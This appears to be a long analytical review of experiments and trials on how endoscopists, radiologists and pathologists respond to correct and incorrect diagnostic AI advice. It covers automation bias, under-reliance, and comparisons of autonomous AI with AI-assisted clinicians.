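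Wrong AI labels appeared to hurt experts more than non-experts, with safety ratios of 0.45 and 0.63 respectively. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to experts more readily accepting wrong "adenoma" labels, probably as a precaution. The results fit this explanation, since labels helped experts recognise more of the adenomas but not more of the other polyps, while non-experts improved at both.

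Part of the gap could also come from how odds ratios are calculated. If wrong labels led both groups to abandon 30% of their correct answers, experts who would have been right about 50% of these polyps would drop to 35%, an odds ratio of 0.54. Non-experts who would have been right about 35% would drop to about 25%, an odds ratio of 0.60. The experts' ratio would be worse even though both groups responded to wrong labels in the same way. The lower safety ratio is therefore weak evidence that experts are poorer judges of AI advice.

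Greater trust in the AI does not explain the gap either. Experts reported less confidence than non-experts in both their own diagnoses and the AI's, and both groups rated the AI's confidence slightly above their own.

### Whether endoscopists with AI beat the AI alone

According to the paper's abstract, endoscopists and AI together outperformed "both agents taken alone", but the claim in the discussion section is only that they outperformed endoscopists alone. Whether the stronger claim holds depends on how one scores uncertain answers. The figures below come from the published results, except for the endoscopists' accuracy excluding uncertain answers, which is calculated from the published counts.

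| | Uncertain answers left out | Uncertain answers counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists without labels | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| Endoscopists with labels | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| AI, as endoscopists read its labels | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| AI, as an automatic rule read its labels | 84.5% | 79.3% |

The AI scores higher in the first column and the aided endoscopists score higher in the second, but neither comparison is fair. Leaving out uncertain answers favors the AI, because the average endoscopist saw no clear verdict from it on 71 of the 504 polyps, and these were probably harder than the rest. Endoscopists answered "uncertain" only about 2% of the time. Counting uncertain answers as errors understates the AI's performance, because "no-prediction" leaves the decision to the doctor and is not a wrong diagnosis.

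A fairer test would compare the AI and the aided endoscopists only on polyps for which the AI gave a clear verdict. Reverberi and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their counts allow an estimate. The aided endoscopists made about 8,480 correct diagnoses out of 10,584. The AI was right in about 7,710 of the 9,086 cases in which they saw a clear verdict. If the endoscopists had matched the AI on those cases, they would have been right in only about 770 of the other 1,498, or 51%. They probably did better than that, since even their very low-confidence diagnoses were right 54% of the time. The AI was therefore probably more accurate than the aided endoscopists on the polyps it labelled.

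By the same arithmetic, the aided endoscopists might have been more accurate overall if they had accepted every clear AI label and used their own first diagnosis for the other polyps. Those first diagnoses would have needed to be right only slightly more than half the time. On accuracy alone, the group probably gave the labels too little weight on average, even though wrong labels misled them in some cases. This rule would suit experts less well than non-experts, and it does not account for the difference in harm between leaving an adenoma and removing a harmless polyp.

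Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, also found that the endoscopists could have got more from the software. They reused the experiment's raw data to simulate a procedure in which an endoscopist and the AI diagnose each polyp separately and a second endoscopist settles any disagreement. Neither endoscopist sees the AI's labels. For experts, this procedure was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than showing them the labels. For non-experts, the gain was 1.1 points, with an interval that included zero. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the extra doctor, who was needed for 20% of polyps in the expert group and 25% in the non-expert group.

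### Limits of the experiment

Every endoscopist worked first without the AI's labels and then with them, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The lack of feedback limited how much they could learn, but judging 504 polyps might still have improved their accuracy. Practice cannot explain why they did worse when the AI was wrong. If they improved between sessions, the experiment overstates the benefit of correct labels and understates the harm of wrong ones.

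The laboratory diagnosis used as the reference standard is also imperfect. Biffi and colleagues found 15 polyps out of 513 on which every endoscopist and the software disagreed with the laboratory. Eleven measured 5 mm or less, and such tiny samples are difficult to handle. The laboratory may have been wrong about some of these. If it was right, the endoscopists and the software made the same mistakes, so their agreement was not a good reason for confidence in the diagnosis.

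Watching a video is much easier than performing a colonoscopy. Introzzi and colleagues point out that endoscopists have to steer the camera, keep track of where it is and expose the bowel lining while they search, and that people perform worse when they do several demanding tasks at once. In the experiment, someone else had already handled the camera and exposed the lining. The endoscopists also had to report the AI's verdict and apparent confidence for every polyp, which may have made them consider the labels more carefully than they would in a clinic. However, they could not move the camera for a better view when they doubted a label.

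The manufacturer was directly involved in the study, as the paper's last author, Andrea Cherubini, works for Cosmo AI, which developed GI Genius. However, the researchers registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data, and they published the raw data, which Berger and colleagues used for their own analysis. This makes the measured effects fairly easy to check, so the manufacturer's involvement is a better reason to question the abstract's generous interpretation than to doubt the effects themselves.

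### What endoscopists do in live practice

Endoscopists at a Montreal hospital used CADx during real examinations between 2022 and 2025. The conference abstract *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 754 polyps under 10 mm from 367 patients. The software labelled each polyp "neoplastic", a class that includes adenomas, or "hyperplastic". Before removing the polyp, the endoscopist either accepted the label or replaced it with their own diagnosis of adenoma, hyperplastic polyp or sessile serrated lesion.

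When endoscopists accepted a "neoplastic" label, it was correct 89.1% of the time. Accepted "hyperplastic" labels were correct only 68.7% of the time, so nearly a third of the polyps that both the software and the doctor labeled hyperplastic were something else. Mistaking a polyp for hyperplastic is the more worrying error because the doctor might leave it in place.

These percentages give the share of accepted labels that were wrong, so they don't measure the rate of over-reliance, which is the share of wrong labels that doctors accepted. If the software produced 60 wrong "hyperplastic" labels and endoscopists rejected 40 of them, they would have caught most of its errors, yet the remaining 20 could still make up a third of the labels they accepted. The abstract does not give the numbers needed to calculate the over-reliance rate or report what the endoscopists thought before they saw the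 label.

Endoscopists also rejected correct labels. They called the polyp a sessile serrated lesion in 29.5% of cases when they overruled a correct "hyperplastic" label, and in 23.4% of cases when they overruled a correct "neoplastic" label. The video experiment could not have detected hyperplastic polyps being mistaken for sessile serrated lesions, because it put both in the same class.

Overruling the software in this way may be sensible even when the endoscopist is wrong. The system has no separate label for sessile serrated lesions, so an endoscopist who suspects one has to rely on their own judgment. Dubois and colleagues consider the resulting errors clinically safe but potentially costly, because patients wrongly recorded as having a serrated lesion may return for unnecessary colonoscopies.

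Dubois and colleagues also describe a pronounced bias towards diagnosing neoplastic lesions. This is consistent with endoscopists upgrading hyperplastic polyps to serrated lesions, but less consistent with their rejecting "neoplastic" labels. If they changed 23.4% of those labels to "sessile serrated lesion", they presumably changed most of the others to "hyperplastic", the only remaining choice. Those mistakes are in the opposite direction to the bias and are not obviously safe.

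An Italian study suggests that endoscopists can also correct the software during live procedures. Rondonotti, Bergna and colleagues (2024), in *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, used GI Genius on 480 polyps of 5 mm or less at a hospital in Como. The software alone correctly labelled 38.1% of the polyps that were not adenomas, while endoscopists who had seen its labels got 58.9% right. Experts got 65.0% right, compared with 52.5% for non-experts.

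Those endoscopists had information the software lacked. They could switch to blue light after seeing the label, and they knew where in the bowel the polyp was. However, Rondonotti and colleagues scored endoscopists only on polyps they had diagnosed with high confidence, which makes the comparison with the software too favourable to them. Overall accuracy was 83.0% for aided endoscopists and 80.5% for the software, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the researchers had received fees or equipment loans from companies that sell endoscopy systems.

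The Como figures cannot show whether the labels improved on what endoscopists would have done alone, because the hospital had no second screen without the overlay for unaided diagnosis. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, a Montreal team, called the clinical benefit of CADx "questionable" in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (2025), because aided diagnosis had not proved more accurate than unaided diagnosis. Endoscopists may therefore gain less in the clinic than the 3.4 points seen in the video experiment.

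## Following wrong advice when reading images

In the polyp video experiment, the software had already found each polyp, so the only bad advice it could give was a wrong label. Software that reads scans can also fail to mark a lesion, leaving the doctor to find it without help. Researchers in breast imaging, brain imaging and pathology have tested how doctors respond to both kinds of failure.

### Two kinds of error and three possible causes

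A doctor makes an error of commission by accepting wrong output from the software, such as a mark on healthy tissue or a benign label on a cancer. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, take these definitions from research on automation in aviation. A doctor who makes either error can send a patient with cancer home. Doctors also overlook lesions when they work alone, so researchers can attribute a missed lesion to the software only if they know that the doctor would otherwise have found it.

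One proposed cause of following wrong advice is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. A radiologist who sees a suspicion score of 80 before examining the image may start from that figure and adjust it too little. Another proposed cause is reduced search, a form of automation complacency. Radiologists may never see a lesion because they pass quickly over areas the AI has not marked, whereas with anchoring they see the lesion but misjudge it.

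Doctors may also accept the advice without weighing it, or even while doubting it. Time pressure could encourage this, but people short of time relied more on automation in some earlier experiments and less in others. Legal worries may matter too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), two of the nine radiologists studied said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences.

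Physicians also defer to wrong advice from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Early detection software in mammography

US regulators approved an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammography, clinics adopted it widely and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit, according to Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that several studies found the software could make radiologists perform worse.

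The usual explanation is that the old software was not good enough. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues suspect that radiologists also relied too much on its marks or second-guessed correct readings because of them. Controlled experiments with wrong advice are a better way to test this conjecture than looking back at past use.

### Planted wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories help determine the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

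| Experience | Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists may have barely distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. They agreed with about 80% of the correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave the correct category only about 20% of the time, so they could have accepted up to 80% of the wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists accepted at most 54.5% of the wrong suggestions. The gap between the groups was clearest when the planted category was too high, with inexperienced radiologists averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

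The table's 60-percentage-point gap in accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The experiment cannot separate the two because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, which left no unaided readings to compare with. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated half the mammograms correctly, right suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the others, and the radiologists alone would have rated only 35% of them correctly, wrong suggestions took away only about 15 points.

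Wrong suggestions probably still do some harm. The very experienced radiologists rated nearly half of the 12 mammograms correctly despite the wrong suggestions, so the images contained enough information for a good reader to overrule the advice. But the experiment is much better evidence that wrong advice reduces accuracy than it is of the size of the reduction.

### When the software misses a cancer

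*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Nottingham, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI advice while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI advice. The software, made by Lunit, marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

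The researchers chose the mammograms so that the software would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

On the cancers the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers unaided, but only five or six with the software. These are errors of omission in the strict sense, because readers missed cancers they had been able to find before.

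The false alarms had the opposite effect. The software had marked something suspicious in all 14 of those mammograms, yet median specificity on them rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader correctly cleared three of the women when working alone and five or six with AI.

The typical reader with AI still wanted to recall more than half of these healthy women, so Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, is too generous in concluding that radiologists handle false alarms well. The rise in specificity also doesn't require any skill at spotting false alarms, because readers recalled fewer women whether or not they had cancer. Those who did have cancer were harmed by this.

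The scores beside the marks probably explain part of this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when they worked alone. The software marked three regions on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then made the mistake. Those marks counted as false alarms in the study because they exceeded the display threshold of 10. But a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers who were already worried about the image. An unmarked cancer scored below 10, which would have been even more reassuring. If so, the radiologists were following the software in both groups.

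The readers also started with many unnecessary recalls, so they had a lot of room to reduce them. Their median specificity of 21% would be far too low for a real screening programme, and it probably reflects the choice of difficult images and the artificially high number of cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same pattern with software from the same company. They used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three radiologists reading this set without AI cleared only 67%, presumably because they came to expect cancer.

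When the three radiologists read the set again with AI, specificity rose to 86% and sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. In their individual readings, they changed their assessment from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only six times. About a third of the changes to "clear" were wrong. After discussing the cases, they missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it.

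Al-Bazzaz and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the software's balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which its users had set for ordinary screening. In a test set with many cancers, this shift leads to fewer recalls, but in a clinic it could lead to more. The original screening radiologists had flagged 64% of these cancers before discussion, while the software alone flagged 69% with the same specificity, so following the software a little more might have helped the radiologists find more cancers.

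### What the eye movements add

Taib and colleagues link the missed cancers to readers searching less. On those mammograms, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, each pause of the eyes shortened from 0.56 seconds without AI to 0.54 with it. Eye movements did not change measurably when the software was right.

These differences are statistically significant but small. The rate of fixations (pauses of the eye) fell by about 6%, while readers' detection of cancers that the software missed fell by almost half. Reduced search may therefore be only part of the explanation. An average rate also doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Some readers may have looked at it and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, which is closer to anchoring or deference than to complacency.

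Where radiologists look may matter more than how often their eyes pause. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at lesions, looked at less of the breast and were slightly more accurate. Searching this way is efficient if the AI marks the right places, but it would make an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

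AI marks do not always speed up reading. In the Nottingham study, readers took a median of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Radiologists in a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, also took longer with marks on the screen, although they reached the lesions sooner.

### Limits of a test set full of errors

Two thirds of the women in the Nottingham test set had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening, and the software was wrong about 28 of the 60 mammograms. Researchers use test sets like this because missed cancers are rare in ordinary screening. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer and the software misses a fifth of those cancers, each reader would have to read about 14,000 mammograms to see 14 that the software missed.

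The drawback is that the results give little indication of how many cancers a screening programme would miss. They also may not reflect how readers behave in routine work. Someone who expects cancer in most images probably searches harder than someone who has seen only healthy breasts all morning, so complacency could be worse in practice. On the other hand, these readers had little experience with AI and might have learned its weaknesses over time.

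As in the polyp video experiment, every reader worked without AI first, and no group did both rounds without it. If readers realised after the first round that they had been recalling too many women, they would have recalled fewer in the second even without the software. This could explain some of the fall in sensitivity as well as the rise in specificity.

### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

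Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable if there are too few. Because the estimate is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves a judgment, as well as whether it reverses one. Rosbach and her co-workers used this task in an experiment they first described in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and analysed further in 2026.

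The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. They estimated the percentage for 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real program, trained on one collection of breast cancer images. The researchers also used it on images from other collections, and it was accurate on about half of them.

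AI advice improved the estimates on average. Without the countdown, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with it from 15.3 to 12.2. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched to the AI's side of that minimum correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38.

The advice made the estimates more accurate, but more of these switches went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Both can happen because an estimate can improve without crossing the threshold, while a small shift can cross it. Moving from 70% to 60% is an improvement if the true figure is 55%, but it doesn't change the classification, whereas moving from 27% to 23% can make a correct classification wrong. Some experts might have made such a small shift without any advice, just by looking at the image again.

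Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in other medical specialties. The 7% is a share of all 560 aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammography results, which look far worse. The wrong switching rate, which counts only cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, would be higher. If there were 120 such cases, for example, it would be 32%.

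To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The model's weights show how much each of these two estimates contributed.

| Estimates included | Weight of expert's first estimate | Weight of AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
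| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, since two independent and equally good estimates deserve equal weight. People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The last row is better evidence of anchoring, because experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own initial estimate. But they gave it much less weight than when it was closer, so they were not following it blindly.

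The model probably overestimates the AI's influence. A first estimate that is far too high or too low is partly due to chance, so a second look would tend to bring it closer to the truth even without advice. Whenever the AI was accurate, this would also bring it closer to the AI's estimate, and the model's estimate of the AI's influence would include that change.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent. There were 19 in each set of 280 estimates, with and without the countdown. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points off, compared with 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, chance could easily explain the gap. The evidence is firmer that experts relied on the AI slightly more when hurried.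 On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The countdown on each image also differs from the pressure in a laboratory, which usually comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Planted errors compared with real ones

Sánchez objects that Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated system that was wrong far more often than software in clinical use, and that the answers had no consequences. These are fair reasons not to apply the study's percentages to a clinic, but weaker reasons to doubt that wrong advice misleads radiologists.

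More frequent AI errors do more total harm. If radiologists follow a third of wrong suggestions, they will be misled in about ten cases out of 100 when 30% of suggestions are wrong, but in only one when 3% are. The share of errors that doctors accept does not necessarily rise, however, and might even fall, because a radiologist who keeps noticing mistakes should become more sceptical.

Planted errors may also be cruder than real ones. Cruder errors should be easier to catch, which would make the high rates of acceptance more worrying. But real errors may occur mostly on difficult images, where the doctor might have been wrong anyway, so following the software would reduce accuracy less. Studies could best address this by testing subtle or real errors.

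AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Pesapane that used subtle errors in AI advice. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. When the advice came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When it came after their own reading, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Both rates were lower when heatmaps accompanied the advice. The second result is stronger evidence that the advice swayed radiologists, because one working alone could easily be off by one category and match the altered suggestion by chance. It also suggests that seeing the AI's answer first is not the main problem, since radiologists gave up correct answers they had already reached.

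Kim and colleagues used false alarms from commercial software that detects aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software, which had raised at least one false alarm on ten of them. They read half the scans with the software in the first session and the other half with it in the second, so practice cannot easily explain the results.

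The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with AI, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced radiologists gave 19 "certainly normal" ratings both with and without AI. Real AI errors can therefore mislead doctors, but in this small study the effect was much more uneven than the planted mammography errors would suggest. The software also clearly helped, as the nine radiologists together found 97% of the aneurysms with it and 88% without it.

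Large screening trials measure the net effect of AI advice, with errors occurring at their real-world rate. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 80.5% for AI-supported reading and 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with identical specificity. The software's mistakes may have misled some readers, but it helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss. Conti, Capetti and colleagues write in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that readers in the trial looked at each mammogram before seeing the software's marks, a safeguard that the Nottingham experiment did not report.

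## Discounting correct advice

Doctors can lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice as well as by following wrong advice. The usual argument that they do so has two premises:

1. The AI working alone is at least as accurate as the doctor working alone.
2. Doctors who see the AI's advice are no more accurate than the AI alone.

Doctors who see an AI's advice but are still less accurate than the AI are discarding useful advice, because they could have matched its accuracy by copying every answer.

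This conclusion follows only if doctors using the AI do worse than the AI alone on the same cases, scored in the same way. In that case, they have changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. If their accuracy equals the AI's, their departures from its advice have done as much good as harm. Averages can also hide doctors who ignore the advice in some cases and follow it too readily in others.

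### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how 227 radiologists use AI predictions on chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each reading, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

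The AI was CheXpert, a research program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several abnormalities. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert uses. Radiologists also estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

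Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33, in Vietnam, read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The researchers varied the order of conditions in both groups, so practice is much less likely to explain the results than in the polyp video and Nottingham mammography experiments. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without AI and then with it.

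Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could share some of the participants' mistakes. The specialists also saw the clinical history, which made the comparison harder for the AI. The main results held up when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

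CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so the first premise holds for most of them. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without the abnormality. Optimally combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

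Open distrust is unlikely to explain why the radiologists discounted correct advice. They had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect.

### Where the predictions helped and harmed

The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

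The clearest evidence of under-reliance comes from cases in which the AI predicted with near certainty that a condition was absent. Radiologists improved when they saw these predictions but remained less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better to accept the predictions outright.

Underweighting cannot explain the losses elsewhere. Radiologists who gave good evidence too little weight would still adjust their assessments in the right direction and do better than they would without the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for another error.

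### Underweighting and double counting

Their model describes how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. In simplified form:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The radiologist's own odds are the odds they would give, without AI, that the abnormality is present. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1 and judges the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what they already know from the image.

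Agarwal and colleagues estimated d at 0.88 and b at only 0.26. At that value of b, an AI prediction that should multiply the odds by nine multiplies them by about 1.8. The researchers call this underweighting "automation neglect".

The other error is treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has an airspace opacity, and the AI gives 30%. If only 20% of all patients have one, the AI's prediction looks like mild evidence for an opacity. A radiologist who treated it as independent and gave it full weight would raise their estimate to 63%.

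But the radiologist has already noticed the suspicious patch. Suppose that, among X-rays where radiologists put the chance of an opacity at 50%, the AI puts it at about 30% for one in ten patients who have an opacity and three in ten who do not. The AI's prediction is then evidence against an opacity, and the radiologist should lower the estimate to 25%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a radiologist who makes both errors would raise it to 53%.

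In this example, underweighting the AI's prediction reduces the error caused by treating it as independent. If the radiologist learned to trust the AI more but still made that mistake, the estimate would move from 53% towards 63%, further from the right answer.

The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how assuming independence distorts the AI's evidence. In the table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard, which is either 0% or 100%.

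| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the AI's evidence look weaker than it is, or leaves it unchanged | 25.1% | Down 9.5 percentage points |
| Makes the evidence look stronger than it is | 52.4% | Up 3.2 points |
| Makes the evidence point the wrong way | 22.5% | Up 4.2 points |

The estimate of 0.26 probably exaggerates how much radiologists underweight the AI. They are right to discount its reading somewhat, because it comes from the same image as their own. In a version of the model where radiologists allow for this overlap correctly, b was 0.53, still well below 1, but that version fitted the data much worse.

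Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimate of the probability that a condition is present, but not to lower it. Fear of liability cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability.

### Assigning each case to a radiologist or the AI

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues favour a form of role separation in which each case is assigned either to a radiologist or to the AI. The AI reads every X-ray first and decides the cases in which it is confident. Radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. Radiologists were more accurate than the AI when it was uncertain, and showing them its uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

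The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on how costly a missed abnormality is compared with a radiologist's time, which the researchers priced at $10 a case. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without AI. This would save about $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read everything, and would reduce errors. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions made them about 4% slower.

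These savings may be hard to achieve in a hospital. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time, but a single X-ray can have a confident prediction for the heart and an uncertain one for the lungs. A radiologist would still have to read that X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult ones.

The recommendation also holds only if radiologists keep making these errors. If they combined the two sources correctly, the best policy would assign many more cases to radiologists working with AI. The participants received instructions and examples, but the experiment did not test whether longer training or experience would correct their errors.

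### The Montreal trial of AI working alone

Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, compared AI alone with endoscopists who had AI advice. They randomly assigned 467 colonoscopy patients in Montreal to one of two groups. In one, the CADx label was the final optical diagnosis for polyps of 5 mm or less. In the other, endoscopists saw the label and then made their own diagnosis. The laboratory report was the reference standard.

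Healio's *Autonomous AI bests AI-assisted endoscopists in optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024) says the trial took place between September 2022 and June 2023 and gives the sensitivity and specificity below.

| | AI alone | Endoscopists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 238 | 229 |
| Polyps | 158 | 179 |
| Correct diagnosis | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Sensitivity for adenoma | 84.8% | 83.6% |
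| Specificity for adenoma | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Same follow-up interval as with the laboratory report | 91.5% | 82.1% |

Endoscopists using AI chose the interval indicated by the laboratory report significantly less often than the AI did alone. In comments quoted in The Hospitalist's *'Automatic' CADx in Colonoscopy*, the researchers suggested that "human intervention could lead to worse outcomes". Fujifilm funded the trial but had no role in its design or data analysis.

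The difference in diagnostic accuracy is much weaker evidence. The trial was designed to check that the AI alone was not substantially worse, and chance could easily explain a gap of five percentage points between groups of this size.

The published percentages also imply that about 71% of the polyps in the AI group were adenomas, compared with 61% in the aided group. Adenomas were easier to classify correctly in both groups, so the AI had the easier set. If two thirds of the polyps in each group had been adenomas, and each group's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the AI would have correctly judged whether a polyp was an adenoma about 78% of the time and aided endoscopists about 77%.

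### Rex's objection

The gap in follow-up intervals is larger. The aided endoscopists chose an interval that was too short for 16.2% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the AI alone. Douglas Rex, a gastroenterologist, thinks the gap comes mostly from the rules of the comparison. In *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, he points out that endoscopists could diagnose sessile serrated lesions, whereas the AI never did. Patients with these lesions need to return sooner than those with hyperplastic polyps.

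Other figures from the trial support this explanation. The published percentages imply that aided endoscopists correctly judged whether a polyp was an adenoma in 136 of 179 cases but identified the exact type in only 129, a difference of seven. For the AI alone, the difference was only about two. Follow-up intervals that were too long, the more dangerous mistake, were about equally rare, at 1.7% with endoscopists and 1.4% with the AI alone.

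According to Rex, neither endoscopists nor any CADx program can reliably distinguish hyperplastic from serrated polyps this small. If so, the AI's label was weak evidence of a polyp's type, and most of the gap reflects endoscopists' overconfidence in their own visual judgment rather than under-reliance on AI in the usual sense.

Even allowing for this objection, the endoscopists' additional diagnoses led to more unnecessarily early colonoscopies, and agreement on intervals would have been better if they had ignored the possibility of a serrated lesion. Some of the early colonoscopies may have been justified, though, because pathologists also mistake serrated lesions for hyperplastic polyps.

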